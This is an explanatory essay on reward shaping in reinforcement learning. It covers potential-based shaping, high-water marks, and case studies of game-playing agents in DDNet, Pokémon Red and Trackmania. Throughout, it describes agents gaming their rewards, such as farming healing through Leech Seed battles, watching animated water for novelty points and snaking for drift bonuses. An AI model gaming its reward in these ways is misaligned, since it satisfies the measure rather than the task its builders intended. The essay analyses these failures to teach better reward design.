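The identity holds for every policy, not just the best one. Klassen points out that a nearly optimal policy in the shaped game is therefore also nearly optimal in the original. This matters because training rarely finds the best policy.

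Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that any shaping that doesn't follow their formula spoils the best policy in some game, though it may do no harm in the game a builder cares about. The course notes *Reward Shaping* add that this claim depends on an assumption about how the game moves between states, and that the paper's main result has roots in work by Porteus from 1975. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) described the full set of reward changes that keep the best policies the same in a given task.

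### Choosing a potential

No choice of potential changes the best policy, as long as the designer applies the formula correctly. A poor choice does make the agent learn slowly, or in practice perhaps not at all. Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024) are therefore slightly off when they advise designers, in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, to choose the potential carefully so that it does not change the best policy.

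In theory the ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. Every state in the shaped game then has a value of zero, and the agent only has to look one step ahead. A designer who knew those values would not need to train an agent, so the practical advice is to approximate them.

Ng, Harada and Russell tested this on a grid where the agent starts in the corner opposite the goal. The agent loses 1 point per step, and each move goes in the chosen direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. A step aimed at the goal therefore moves the agent roughly 0.8 tiles closer on average, so they estimated the agent's future score as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used that as the potential. They also tried a potential half that size, a deliberately worse estimate.

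A second version of the grid had four numbered flags that the agent had to collect in order before going to the goal. Distance to the goal is a bad guide here, because an agent that goes straight to the goal skips the flags. The potential instead depended on how many flags the agent had collected. If the whole trip takes about 80 steps, each flag raises the potential by 16, because collecting it leaves about 16 fewer steps to go. For this to work, the state has to include both the agent's position and the flags it has collected. Ng, Harada and Russell report that potentials based on distances and subgoals can substantially reduce learning time.

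Potential-based shaping can't fix a wrong original reward, because it preserves the best policy for whatever reward function the designer began with. Adding it to the score in the boat race would have left the circling boat with the same advantage over a boat that finished.

### Why the potential must be zero at the end

Amateur projects nearly always train in episodes that end. The formula needs one more rule for these episodes because the sum of the shaping rewards still contains γᵀΦ(s_T), the discounted potential of the final state. If different endings have different potentials, this term makes some endings more rewarding than others.

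Suppose the goal of a level is 40 tiles away in a straight line, and the potential Φ is the number of tiles closer the agent has got, so Φ is 0 at the start. A pit lies on the direct line. The agent can reach it in 30 steps and get 30 tiles closer, but can't climb out. The route that reaches the goal takes 200 steps. The agent gets no closer than its starting distance for the first 160 steps, then covers the last 40 tiles directly. Reaching the goal earns the agent 100 points, which are worth about 13.5 at the start after discounting.

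If falling into the pit ends the episode and the builder leaves the pit's potential at 30, the agent collects 0.99³⁰ × 30 ≈ 22.2 points of shaping by jumping in. Reaching the goal earns 13.5 for finishing and 5.4 from the potential left there, or 18.9 in total. Jumping into the pit is therefore the best policy, which the theorem supposedly rules out.

The theorem applies to a game that runs forever. In such a game, an agent sitting in the pit would receive 0.99 × 30 − 30 = −0.3 on every later step, and those penalties would exactly cancel the shaping reward it gained on the way down. When the episode stops, the agent never receives them. Setting the potential to zero in every final state applies the whole penalty at once. The last step into the pit then gives about −29, the shaping adds up to zero, and the real route scores 13.5 points higher.

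Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, drew attention to this requirement, which is easy to get wrong in code. The potential must be zero at the goal as well as in the pit. With this potential, the agent's last step to the goal therefore carries a shaping penalty of 39, which a builder reading the logs may mistake for a bug and remove. A potential that naturally reaches zero at the goal, like the one in the corridor, avoids this penalty, but the builder still has to set it to zero when the agent dies.

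### How a high-water mark differs

Hobbyists use high-water marks more readily than potentials, probably because the code is a single comparison and never subtracts anything. A high-water mark resembles potential-based shaping but does not meet the theorem's conditions.

Moving from the fourth tile to the fifth earns 1 point the first time and nothing later, so the reward depends on where the agent has been as well as where it is. A potential depends only on the current state. A builder can fix this by counting the record of past progress as part of the state, as Ng, Harada and Russell did with the flags. The agent should also be able to see the record in its observation. Otherwise, identical moves earn different rewards for no reason the network can detect, which makes the value of a move harder to learn.

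The other gap remains even then. If m is the old record and m′ is the new one, the high-water reward is m′ − m, while the formula requires γm′ − m. The difference is (1 − γ)m′, so with γ = 0.99 the agent receives an extra 1% of its record on every step compared with proper shaping.

In the level with the pit, that extra 1% makes jumping into the pit the best policy under the high-water mark. An agent in the pit has a record of 30 and effectively receives 0.3 per step, which cancels the penalty that potential-based shaping would have applied. The agent therefore keeps everything it earned on the way down, about 26.0 points after discounting. The real route earns 6.6 for its new records, which all come near the end, and 13.5 for finishing, for a total of 20.2 (figures are rounded).

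Still, an agent can't farm a high-water mark. The total reward for progress in this level is at most 40 points per episode, because the record can't rise beyond the goal. The agent can make a single bad choice that earns reward once, but a finite finish bonus can outweigh it. Here a bonus above about 143 makes the real route better, and the builder can calculate this threshold in advance from the length of the level. By contrast, the bonus needed to beat pacing grew without limit as the discount factor approached 1.

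The limit on total reward holds only if the record of progress lasts as long as the agent can keep collecting reward. Some games return a dead player to the last checkpoint and continue. If the code resets the record at each death but the episode continues, the agent can collect the reward for the same stretch again after each death. This is the same exploit as pacing back and forth, but over a longer distance. Similarly, a builder who rewards raising creatures' levels in Pokémon Red has to decide what happens to the reward when the total level falls.

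### A teleporter out of reach

A 2026 project on DDNet, an online platform game in which players jump and swing through obstacle courses, shows what can go wrong after a builder has dealt with farming. The first version rewarded the agents for checkpoints, and they headed for a teleporter they could not reach.

The builder responded to this problem by changing what counted as progress. The second version took a path from a human player's replay and rewarded the agents for advancing along it. Rewarding each bit of progress only once, penalizing retreat or using a potential function would not have solved the problem, because the target would have stayed the same.

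Distance along a path that a human player has completed is a much better estimate of the remaining work than straight-line distance. Straight-line distance ignores walls, so a spot just behind a wall from the target seems close even though the remaining route may be very long. In the terms of the shaping theorem, distance along the player's path is closer to the true value of each state. Builders of Trackmania agents use reference paths for much the same purpose.

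This is consistent with the theorem, under which even a bad potential leaves the best policy unchanged, because an agent in training still has to find that policy by trial and error. Suppose a dead end brings it 30 tiles closer to the target. It can walk out again, but it would lose about 30 points of shaping on the way and would see no gain until it had found the right route. An agent that explores by varying its actions slightly at random will rarely get that far. With a high-water mark, the agent loses no reward on the way out, but it also gains none, so it has no signal to follow.

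A reference path has drawbacks. Someone has to play the level first, and the agent's reward follows that person's route, so a faster line through a different part of the map may earn nothing until the agent rejoins the path. The code also has to determine which point on the path the agent has reached. If it simply picks the nearest one, and the path doubles back on the other side of a thin wall, an agent standing at the wall may appear to have jumped far ahead. That would bring back the fault the path was meant to remove. One way to prevent this is to search only the next short stretch of path each time.

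The DDNet project also started agents from checkpoints, but only ones they had proved they could reach. This gave them more practice on later sections. If an agent always begins at the start and passes each of ten sections half the time, it reaches the last one in only about one episode in 500. An agent that begins at the ninth checkpoint practises the last section every time.

Requiring agents to reach a checkpoint before they can be placed there stops a builder from putting them in a part of the map they can't get to from the start, where they would learn skills they never need. The list of checkpoints that agents have reached by their own play also gives the builder a direct record of progress on the task, independent of the reward. The builder could use it to see early on that agents were stuck, even while their return was rising.

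When an agent starts at a checkpoint in the middle of a level, the high-water mark has to start there too. If the mark starts at zero, the agent's first step earns reward for all the progress before the checkpoint, which the agent did not make. Potential-based shaping needs no adjustment, because the starting potential is the same for every policy that starts at that checkpoint.

### A drone under its platform

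A write-up of a drone that was meant to land on a platform describes a related failure, in which the agent learned to hover below the platform. The write-up attributes this to rewarding the agent for its current state, and proposes rewarding transitions between states instead.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* also distinguishes direct shaping, which rewards the agent with the current value of Φ on every step, from the potential-based version, which rewards an improvement in Φ. If hovering near the platform earns 0.5 per step, then with a discount factor of 0.99 it is worth 50 points, more than a landing that ends the episode and gives a bonus of 10. If the agent is rewarded only for getting closer, hovering earns nothing.

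The proposal is sound but incomplete, because the bicycle agent also had a reward for transitions. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded movement towards the goal, and their agent farmed that reward because moving away carried no penalty. A drone with the same one-sided reward could bob up and down beneath the platform and earn points on each rise. The builder has to penalize moving away, or reward the drone only when it gets closer to the platform than it has been before.

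When the drone is just below a platform, it is very close to it in a straight line, but it has to fly out, up and over to land. A reward for reducing the distance would no longer give the drone points for staying underneath, but it would still lead the drone there, and the drone would then lose points by flying around the edge. Measuring the distance along a route that passes above the platform would fix this, for the same reason that the human path helped in DDNet.

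Potential-based shaping removes the net reward for going in loops, but the agent still has to learn the task, and it may fail to do so even when shaping is combined with other sensible measures. *Learning Obstacle-Avoiding Drone Navigation with PPO and SAC*, a Stanford student project by Du, trained drones to fly to a target past obstacles. It combined potential-based shaping with other reward terms and a curriculum that moved from easy tasks to harder ones. The training metrics improved considerably, but the drone did not succeed in any evaluation episode.

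## What happened when the Pokémon Red projects patched their rewards?

Pokémon Red has the best public record of amateurs repeatedly patching the rewards for the same game. Peter Whidden released a first agent in October 2023 and later rewrote its rewards. He then worked with Pleines and others on the 2025 paper, for which they removed the rewards one at a time to see what each did. In the same year, David Rubinstein, another co-author, worked with several collaborators to train an agent that finished the game. Each project built on the one before, so some rewards appear in more than one.

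### From new pixels to new tiles

Whidden's video, *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), begins with a reward for novelty. The agent earned a point whenever it reached a new screen, measured by how many pixels differed from the screens the code had stored. Whidden ran 40 attempts at once, each covering two hours of game time in about six minutes on a sped-up emulator, according to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*.

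A builder can use this kind of novelty reward without knowing anything about the game, even where the towns are, because an agent that has seen everything nearby has to go somewhere else to earn more reward.

In one attempt, though, the agent stood still in Pallet Town, the starting town, and looked at the water. HyScaler's *AI Excels at Learning Pokémon Red in 50,000 Hours* explains that this spot has animated water, animated grass and pacing townspeople, so nearly every frame counted as new. Whidden concluded in the video that, by the project's objective, "admiring the scenery" was more rewarding than exploring the rest of the world.

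The reward already counted each picture only once, like a high-water mark. That didn't help because there were so many pictures. Suppose the water and grass have eight animation frames between them, and two townspeople can each stand on any of ten tiles. The agent could then see 8 × 10 × 10 = 800 different pictures from one spot. A once-only rule limits farming only if the agent can't produce new things to be rewarded for without making progress.

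80 Level's *AI Learns to Play Pokemon Red* reports that Whidden had to change the rules after this. One simple change is to require more pixels to differ before a screen counts as new, since a patch of moving water covers only part of the picture. But this makes it more likely that new places won't count as new. Cave passages in this game look much the same, so an agent can walk a long way through a cave without seeing a very different screen. The agent in the video never got out of Mt. Moon, the cave between the first and second gyms, and pixel novelty may be part of the reason.

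Whidden later removed pixels from the reward. The second version of the code in *Train RL agents to play Pokemon Red*, which Whidden shares on GitHub as PWhiddy, rewards new map coordinates instead of new screens. An agent standing by the water gets no further reward when the water moves, because it is still on the same tile. Two stretches of cave that look identical have different coordinates, so the agent is rewarded for exploring both. Agents trained with this version reach Cerulean City, on the far side of Mt. Moon.

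The coordinate reward closed the water exploit, because the code no longer rewards watching an animation. It is less clear whether the new reward got the agent through the cave, because the repository mentions other changes in the same version. HyScaler also reports that Whidden had changed some rewards and tried a different learning algorithm by the time an agent first reached Cerulean.

The patch also tied the reward to this one game, because reading the player's position requires finding where the game stores it in memory. The pixel novelty reward would have worked unchanged on many other games.

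### Paying for levels

An agent rewarded only for seeing new things ran away from every battle, because fighting takes time and shows it little that is new. Whidden therefore added a reward for the total level of the party, the group of up to six Pokémon that the player carries. Agents began to fight and catch Pokémon, but then two other odd behaviours appeared.

One problem began at a Pokémon Center, where the player heals the party and can store Pokémon in a computer. An agent that pressed enough buttons at the computer put some of its party into storage, which lowered the party's total level and lost the agent a large amount of reward. After that, the agent avoided Pokémon Centers, so it stopped healing.

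Ordinary training can produce this behavior, though much of the coverage called it trauma. The algorithm makes the actions that came before a large loss less likely, and entering the Pokémon Center was one of them. Once the agent stops going in, it misses the many visits that would have done no harm. Whidden said in the video that a single loss was enough to cause this. That is possible, but with 40 games running at once, it would be hard to trace the change to one visit.

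GamesRadar reports that the agent would not heal until Whidden adjusted the rewards again. Two simple changes would remove the loss from storing a Pokémon, but one creates a new exploit. If the code ignores every fall in total level but still rewards every rise, an agent can repeatedly store a level-12 Pokémon and take it out again, collecting 12 levels' worth of reward each time. If the code instead gives a reward only when the total passes its previous record in that game, neither storing a Pokémon nor taking it back affects the reward.

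The other behaviour involved Magikarp, a nearly useless fish that a salesman near Mt. Moon offers at a high price. Buying it adds a level-5 Pokémon to the party, which is a quick way to gain five levels. GamesRadar puts the number of purchases at over 10,000. The salesman sells only one Magikarp per game, so those purchases were spread across more than 10,000 playthroughs. A builder could reasonably leave the exploit alone, because it could never earn more than five levels in one game and used up only some money and a place in the party.

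Whidden also noticed that agents always took the same strange path from Pallet Town to their first wild Pokémon, which guaranteed that they would catch it with one ball. Pleines and colleagues explain that the game's random numbers depend on the player's button presses, so the same presses from the same starting point always give the same result. Speedrunners use this deliberately. Pleines and colleagues suggest that a builder who wants to prevent it could begin each episode with a few random presses.

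One early obstacle, which involved no exploit, was a parcel that the player receives in the second town and has to carry back to the first. The agent had great difficulty turning back, which is unsurprising because the reward was for new sights and the way back had none. Whidden removed the errand from the task by starting every game after the delivery, with a water Pokémon called Squirtle already in the party. Pleines and colleagues kept this starting point for most of their experiments, and so did Rubinstein's group, though with a different Pokémon.

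### Four rewards, removed one at a time

Pleines and colleagues reward four things and add them together. HP, or hit points, is a Pokémon's health, and L is the total level of the party:

- **Events:** 2 points for each completed event, such as beating an important trainer.
- **Navigation:** 0.005 points for each map coordinate that is new in this episode.
- **Healing:** 2.5 × Σ (HP after − HP before) ÷ maximum HP, summed over the party, whenever HP rises.
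- **Levels:** 0.5 × min(L, (L − 22) ÷ 4 + 22).

Navigation is the coordinate reward from Whidden's second version. The level formula reduces the Magikarp problem but doesn't remove it. Each level counts for 0.5 points until the party's levels add up to 22, and for 0.125 after that. A new level-5 Magikarp is therefore worth 2.5 points to a weak party, more than a story event, but only about 0.6 to a stronger one. The formula gives a running total, so the agent presumably receives only the change in it. Otherwise a single level-6 Pokémon would earn 3 points on every step.

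Pleines and colleagues trained each version five times and tested every run on 30 episodes at each of 25 points during training. The results below come from each version's best point, which makes every version look somewhat better than it is. Each figure is based on 150 test episodes but only five training runs, and results often vary much more between runs than between episodes.

The tests track seven milestones, from reaching the first forest to finishing the story in Cerulean City. Skilled people passed all seven in thirty playthroughs. The standard agent, which starts with Squirtle and has all four rewards, passed an average of 4.2.

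### The healing exploit

The healing reward was there to encourage agents to look after their party. Agents that started with Bulbasaur, a plant Pokémon, found another way to earn it:

1. The agent walks into Mt. Moon and meets a wild Zubat, a bat that is common there.
2. Bulbasaur uses Leech Seed, which moves some of Zubat's health to Bulbasaur every turn.
3. Zubat uses Leech Life, which takes health from Bulbasaur and heals Zubat.
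4. The two keep draining each other, so the battle goes on almost without end. Every time Bulbasaur's health rises, the agent earns reward.
5. Before Bulbasaur faints, the agent goes to a Pokémon Center, earns another reward for a full heal, and can start again.

The formula subtracts the old health from the new, but the code applies it only when health has gone up, so losing health carries no penalty. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle reward had the same fault. The healing reward is also large. Regaining a tenth of one Pokémon's health earns 0.25 points, as much as walking onto 50 new tiles, and regaining all of it earns more than completing an event.

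The Bulbasaur agents healed about 399 times per episode, compared with about 13 for the standard agent. They visited Pokémon Centers 88 times, compared with 19. They reached Mt. Moon in 94% of episodes but never reached Cerulean City.

The Squirtle agents had the same reward function but mostly avoided this. Squirtle can't learn Leech Seed, so they had no equally easy way to lose and regain health in a battle. A builder who tested only Squirtle might have thought the healing reward was safe.

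Three other versions of the agent used a cruder form of the exploit: one that started with Charmander, one with memory, and one that chose its own starter. In at least one of the five runs for each version, the agent fought wild Pokémon near Pallet Town and went home to the player's mother, who heals the party for free. These agents never got far from the start.

Averages across runs can hide an exploit that appears in only one of them. The agent that chose its own starter beat Brock, the first gym leader, in 79% of episodes, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points between runs. Four runs at 99% and one at zero would produce those numbers. If that is what happened, no run had a success rate near the average, and someone who trained only once would have had a four in five chance of missing the exploit.

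### What happened without the healing reward

Pleines and colleagues then retrained five versions of the agent without the healing reward. In each cell, the first figure is with the reward and the second is without it. "Fast" is the standard agent with quicker text and no battle animations.

| Agent | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean City | Beat Misty | Pokémon Center visits per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
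| Standard (Squirtle) | 99% → 99% | 85% → 91% | 27% → 7% | 19 → 0.04 |
| Fast (Squirtle) | 98% → 97% | 93% → 73% | 33% → 12% | 111 → 0.01 |
| Charmander | 69% → 94% | 53% → 88% | 2% → 0% | 58 → 0.01 |
| Agent chooses | 79% → 97% | 75% → 45% | 29% → 1% | 44 → 0.01 |
| Bulbasaur | 95% → 97% | 0% → 26% | 0% → 0% | 88 → 0.01 |

After the patch, the agent starting with Bulbasaur healed about 9 times per episode, down from 399, and got through Mt. Moon to Cerulean City in about a quarter of episodes. The agent starting with Charmander also improved. Its success against Brock now varied little between runs, which would be expected if it had stopped farming the reward.

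But every version almost stopped using Pokémon Centers, which serve as checkpoints as well as places to heal. If the whole party faints, the player wakes up at the last Center they visited, or at home in Pallet Town if they haven't visited one. Agents without the healing reward lost their whole party about nine or ten times per episode, and each time they had to walk back from Pallet Town.

The healing reward had therefore been reinforcing behavior that nobody had written into it. When Pleines and colleagues removed it, the standard agent's success rate against Misty, the second gym leader, fell from 27% to 7%, and the average level of its strongest Pokémon fell from 27.5 to 23.4. With the reward, three of the five versions had sometimes completed the quest for Bill, a character whose errand opens the way to the next city. Without it, none did.

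By itself, the fall against Misty could easily be luck. The gap was 20 percentage points between two groups of five runs, and the standard deviation between runs was about 30 points with the healing reward and 10 without it. However, the Fast agent and the one that chose its own starter showed similar falls, which makes luck less likely. The drop in Center visits is clear, since it was nearly total in all five versions.

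The Fast agent visited Centers an average of 111 times per episode, more often than the Bulbasaur agent, with a standard deviation of 134. People visited them about 13 times. Pleines and colleagues do not list the Fast agent among those that exploited healing, but these figures suggest that some of its runs visited Centers far more than necessary. It was still one of the best agents in the study. Apparently an agent can make progress while collecting a lot of unnecessary reward, as long as it doesn't have to stay in one place to collect it.

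The healing reward could also have been changed instead of removed. Subtracting points for lost health would have made the Leech Seed battle roughly break even. Rewarding the agent once for each new Pokémon Center it uses would have left nothing to farm in Mt. Moon and still taught the agent to move its checkpoint forward. The paper does not test either idea. Its experiment compares the faulty reward with no healing reward, so it can show that the reward was useful but not whether a better version would have kept the benefit.

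### Too much exploration, and a reward nobody needed

Removing the navigation reward left agents stuck near the start, and multiplying it by ten was nearly as bad. With the larger reward, agents beat Brock in only 4% of episodes and avoided battles and menus, because steps spent on them covered no new ground.

At 0.05 points per tile, the 3,284 tiles that this agent visited in an average episode were worth 164 points, while its 16 events were worth at most 33. The standard agent instead earned more from events, with up to 104 points compared with about 21 from tiles.

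The agent with the larger exploration reward explored less than the standard agent, which visited 4,275 tiles. There are probably two reasons. The road east is closed until the player beats Brock, so an agent that won't fight runs out of new places. The agent also completed 35 fewer events, and since each event adds 2,048 steps to the episode, it had roughly 72,000 fewer steps in which to explore. An agent that gave more weight to future rewards would have fought Brock to reach the tiles beyond him, but the project's discount factor made those distant tiles count for almost nothing.

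Surprisingly, agents trained without the level reward passed more milestones than any other version in the study, 4.6 compared with 4.2 for agents that had the reward. Their strongest Pokémon still reached level 27.5 on average. The main visible change was a smaller party, down from 3.5 Pokémon to 1.6.

Pleines and colleagues suggest that rewarding events was enough. Most events early in the game are battles against trainers, which also give a lot of experience, so an agent that pursues events gains levels anyway. Whidden had added the level reward to stop the first agent from running away from battles, but it then caused a problem with the storage computer. In the later set-up, which rewarded beating trainers directly, the level reward may have only encouraged agents to collect Pokémon. Because the standard deviations were 0.7 and 0.2 milestones, it is safer to conclude that removing the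 level reward did no obvious harm than that removing it helped.

This spread affects nearly every comparison in the study. Pleines and colleagues note that the different versions would be hard to tell apart if the training curves showed standard deviations. The large effects, such as the collapse without a navigation reward or the 399 heals, are still clear despite the spread, but the ranking of the better agents might well change with another five seeds.

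Some failures came from the agents' lack of memory rather than their rewards. Bill's quest requires three actions in the right order inside a house, and the game resets them if the player leaves. The Fast agent entered the house in 71% of episodes but finished the quest in only 19%. The agent with memory reached Cerulean City much less often, in 49% of episodes, but it finished the quest in 48%. It could keep track of what it had just done, and a bonus for Bill's quest would not have given the other agents that ability.

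No version reached the third gym. A small tree blocks the way. To remove it, the player has to get a move called Cut, teach it to a suitable Pokémon, and use it from a menu while facing the tree. Pleines and colleagues thought teaching an agent to do this would take another reward, and warned that each added reward risks creating new exploits.

### Changing the game as well as the reward

Rubinstein and colleagues wanted an agent that could finish the whole game, which takes a new player about 25 hours. In March 2025 they announced on the forum Hacker News that they had succeeded (*Beating Pokemon Red with RL and <10M Parameters*, 2025). They trained the agent with PPO, using a network of fewer than 10 million parameters. A training run took between seven hours and a week.

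They still relied on shaping, but they also changed what the agent had to do. *The Pokémon Environment*, their account of the set-up, divides the agent's behaviour into "emergent" parts, which it had to learn, and "scripted" parts, which the program did for it. They had hoped to use no scripts, but they scripted tasks that seemed to need human intuition, such as guessing what a move does from its name, and tasks they did not consider central to Pokémon.

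The move from the tree problem shows why they gave in. *Field Interactions and Exploration* explains that teaching a Pokémon such a move and using it takes at least 17 button presses. With seven buttons, the chance of pressing one particular sequence of 17 at random is about 1 in 230 trillion. More than one sequence works, and a trained agent doesn't press buttons at random, but it can't learn from a reward at the end of such a sequence if it never reaches it.

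Their scripts and extra rewards each removed a problem and also some part of the game:

| Change | Problem it dealt with | What the agent no longer had to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Throwing away ordinary items when the bag is full | No room for items that the story requires | Managing the bag |
| Unlimited money | Getting stuck for good at the Safari Zone, which charges for entry | Earning and saving money |
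| Blocking the exit from Indigo Plateau, where the last battles take place | Probably, agents walking away before the end | Staying to finish |
| Scripts for Surf, Strength, Flash and the Poké Flute | Long sequences that agents had no reason to try | Using these moves and items, and solving the boulder puzzles |
| Extra reward for particular maps | Agents wandering instead of following the story | Working out where to go next |

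Most of these changes did not patch an exploit. An agent with a full bag has made a mistake it can't undo rather than hacked its reward. The mistake may not matter until hours later, so the agent has little chance of learning from it. Unlimited money and automatic item disposal prevent such dead ends. They may also reduce the consequences of some behaviour, since a player with endless money loses nothing by buying a Magikarp.

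Blocking the exit is closer to a patch for an exploit. Like Mudireddy and Patibandla removing the Start button, it is environment hardening, which removes the means of an exploit instead of changing the reward. The builder has to know what to block, but doesn't have to find the right size for a penalty.

### Rewards for particular maps

The project added the map rewards in response to reward hacking. A project member said on Hacker News that before key areas earned extra reward, too few agents stayed in the Rocket Hideout, an underground base that the player has to clear. They said the others wandered the world "reward hacking".

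A reward for new coordinates should run out, but the project's code suggests why this one may not have. Because an episode lasted for an entire game, Rubinstein and colleagues divided it into "mini-episodes". At the end of each one, the program cleared its record of the places the agent had visited, while the game carried on, so every old tile counted as new. If those tiles earned reward again, an agent could keep walking round familiar towns and never need to enter the hideout. Any high-water mark has this weakness if it resets while the agent can still collect reward.

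The resets are there, however, because the story sends the player back to places from early in the game, including the city with the last gym. Without them, an agent that had already collected all the reward in those places would have no incentive to cross them again. Whidden's first agent had the same difficulty with the parcel.

Wild battles caused another detour, with agents ending up in Lavender Tower fighting Gastly, a ghost Pokémon. During development the project had a script that disabled wild battles, which would have hidden this problem and made the game easier. Rubinstein and colleagues later removed that script, along with others that maximized the Pokémon's stats and used Cut automatically.

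Extra reward for the right maps drew the agents to where the story continues. It also gave them information that a human player has to get by talking to characters in the game. A commenter on Hacker News said the project "smuggles in" game knowledge through its rewards. The builders largely agree. In *Results and Concluding Thoughts*, they call the map rewards their "least favorite addition overall" and say they don't know how to remove these rewards while the agent can't understand on-screen text.

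A program that can read might not need such rewards. A member of the project thought that a language model could have handled much of the work needed for Cut. But reading the dialogue evidently leaves a lot of the navigation problem unsolved. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, has since beaten Pokémon Red, but only after more than a year of attempts by successive versions. *On getting unstuck* recounts that several versions never got past Mt. Moon, and that one decided it had to let all its Pokémon faint to escape.

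### What finishing the game proved

The project also changed how agents trained. Whenever one agent completed a required objective, the program saved its game and all the other agents continued from that save, a method the builders call swarming. This kept the agents in the same part of the story, so that the training data did not become too varied to learn from. But a single success, even a lucky one, could also carry every agent past an obstacle, so progress during training is a poor measure of how often an agent could pass that obstacle unaided. Rubinstein and colleagues would like to drop swarming and many of the rewards based on knowledge of the game, but they expect this to make training slower or less stable.

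An agent that finishes the game does not necessarily play all of it well. About half of the objectives involve winning battles, but the builders report in *Pokémon Battling* that they did not need to teach battling. One participant in the Hacker News discussion said the agents more or less tried options at random and picked attacks that do damage, and thought it would be a stretch to call them good at battling.

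The builders report that they had seen winning runs with each script removed on its own, but had not yet managed a stable run with all of them switched off, which they attributed partly to bugs. Removing scripts one at a time can miss how much the agent depends on them together. The builders list eight scripts that remained in use. If removing any one of them halved the agent's chance of finishing, and the effects were independent, winning runs would still turn up when each script was removed on its own. With all eight removed, the chance would fall to 1/256 of its original value.

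## Can a bonus be withdrawn once a racing agent has learned from it?

A bonus like the Pokémon project's map rewards would do less harm if the builder could remove it once the agent had learned from it. A hobbyist has tried this in Trackmania, a series of racing games. The real goal is a low lap time, which the game measures to a fraction of a second, so a builder can check whether any patch lowers it.

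### Distance along a human's path

The agent gets its lap time only at the finish, too late to guide one that can't yet steer. Most builders therefore reward progress along a path that a person has driven. Hall of Dreams describes three versions:

- TMRL, by Yann Bouteiller and Edouard Geze of Polytechnique Montréal, records one human run on each track and rewards the car for how much of that path it covers in a given time.
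- PedroAI rewards the car's speed in the direction of the path, and adds a bonus for finishing.
- Linesight, built for the 2008 game Trackmania Nations Forever, rewards the distance covered along the path over the next seven seconds.

Rewarding raw speed would be simpler, but the quickest way round a sharp bend often involves slowing down.

Progress along the path agrees well with lap time over a whole lap, but may not over a second or two. The video creator Yosh had cars that kept hitting walls, which Shaw (2023), in *This AI-Driven Trackmania Bot Can’t Be Beat*, attributes to short-term reward.

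Suppose a car enters a bend at 50 metres per second. If it keeps that speed, it covers 100 metres in two seconds, hits the wall, and then continues at 20 metres per second. If it slows to 40 metres per second, it gets round without crashing. The car that crashes is 20 metres ahead after two seconds, level after three, and 40 metres behind after five. An agent that gives little weight to anything more than two seconds away will keep its speed and crash. Linesight's seven-second window is long enough to include the distance lost in a crash like this one.

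Yosh's agent kept hitting walls even after more training, according to The Autopian's *How A YouTuber Spent Years Teaching AI How To Beat Him*. The problem went away after Yosh changed the learning algorithm, the reward weights and other settings, so it's impossible to tell which change worked. Yosh called this process "a trial and error loop of guessing what to fix", as quoted in GamesRadar+'s *It took 3 years to build an "unbeatable" racing AI*.

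An agent can also drive poorly because it lacks information about the track, and a builder who blames the reward could spend months adjusting it without fixing the problem. Neinders compared TMRL with Sony's GT Sophy and found that both used the same algorithm and similar reward functions. But TMRL's agent saw only its distance from the edges of the road, while Sony's also received the shape of the track ahead. Hall of Dreams reports that when Neinders gave a Trackmania agent that information, its time on TMRL's test track fell from 44.4 to 38.4 seconds. The average human time was 37.0 seconds.

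### Yosh's temporary bonus

A neo-slide keeps a car's speed up through tight corners. The driver steers fully, stops steering for a split second, then steers again while braking. People learn it easily once someone explains it, but a bad neo-slide is slower than not doing one. Yosh reasoned that the agent had almost certainly tried the move by chance during hundreds of hours of practice, lost time, and had no reason to try it again.

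The accounts of Yosh's work by Hall of Dreams, The Autopian and PC Gamer's *One man's years-long quest to train an 'unbeatable' Trackmania AI* together give this sequence:

1. Yosh let the agent use the brakes and rewarded it for drifting of any kind.
2. The agent drifted constantly. It snaked from side to side down the straights, collecting the bonus at a low speed.
3. Yosh limited the bonus to drifts above a certain speed. The agent still earned it whether or not the slide saved time.
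4. Once the agent had mastered the neo-slide, Yosh removed the bonus. At first it went on sliding everywhere.
5. As training continued under the changed reward, the agent gradually dropped the slides that didn't help and kept the ones that did.

The snaking in step 2 was an ordinary exploit, and the speed limit in step 3 an ordinary patch. The unusual part is step 4. Some invented numbers show why it matters. Suppose the bonus for one slide is worth as much to the agent as saving 0.4 seconds:

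| Manoeuvre | Real effect on lap time | Worth to the agent with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsy slide in a tight corner | loses 0.3 s | +0.1 s |
| Practised slide in a tight corner | saves 0.2 s | +0.6 s |
| Practised slide on a straight | loses 0.1 s | +0.3 s |

Without the bonus, the agent never learns to slide well, because its clumsy early attempts slow it down. With a permanent bonus, it learns to slide but also does so on every straight. Removing the bonus after the agent has learned leaves it with the values in the middle column, and it can then slide well enough to gain from the second row.

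Unlike potential-based shaping, a drift bonus changes which policy is best, so the agent can earn more reward by wasting time as long as the bonus remains.

Removing the bonus restores the original goal, but the agent still has to unlearn its habit. This takes time because many racing agents learn from a store of past steps, each saved with the reward it earned at the time. Rulka, a hobby project discussed below, keeps up to 200,000 steps by default, or nearly three hours of driving at 20 decisions a second. Slides from before the change stay in such a store, with the old bonus still counted in their reward, until newer steps replace them.

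A sliding habit could also last longer, because an agent that slides at every corner has little recent experience of taking corners normally and may misjudge how well that works. Random exploration helps only a little, because one random button press lasting a twentieth of a second doesn't show what a whole corner without a slide would be like. Exploration also usually shrinks as training goes on. The leftover slides would no longer be reward hacking, since they earn nothing, but they would still slow the agent down. If the builder instead removes the bonus too early, while the agent's slides are still clumsy, the agent stops using them.

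The evidence for the method is one project's account, with no comparison run in which the agent never had the bonus. It is also unclear how much time the neo-slide saved. On his large maze-like track, Yosh had used the brakes to drift round corners and set a time about nine seconds faster than before. GamesRadar+ reports that the agent beat this time while it still had no brakes, which The Autopian says happened after around 100 hours of training. Yosh's result shows that an agent can keep the useful part of a habit after the bonus is withdrawn, but it doesn't show that the agent would have been slower if it had never had the bonus.

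### Bonuses that stayed on

The Rulka project, also called TrackMania RL, has published more careful measurements. Its *Documentation* describes Rulka as a fork (a modified copy) of Linesight's code. Rulka's test track was A01, the first level of Trackmania Nations Forever, which good players finish in about 24 seconds.

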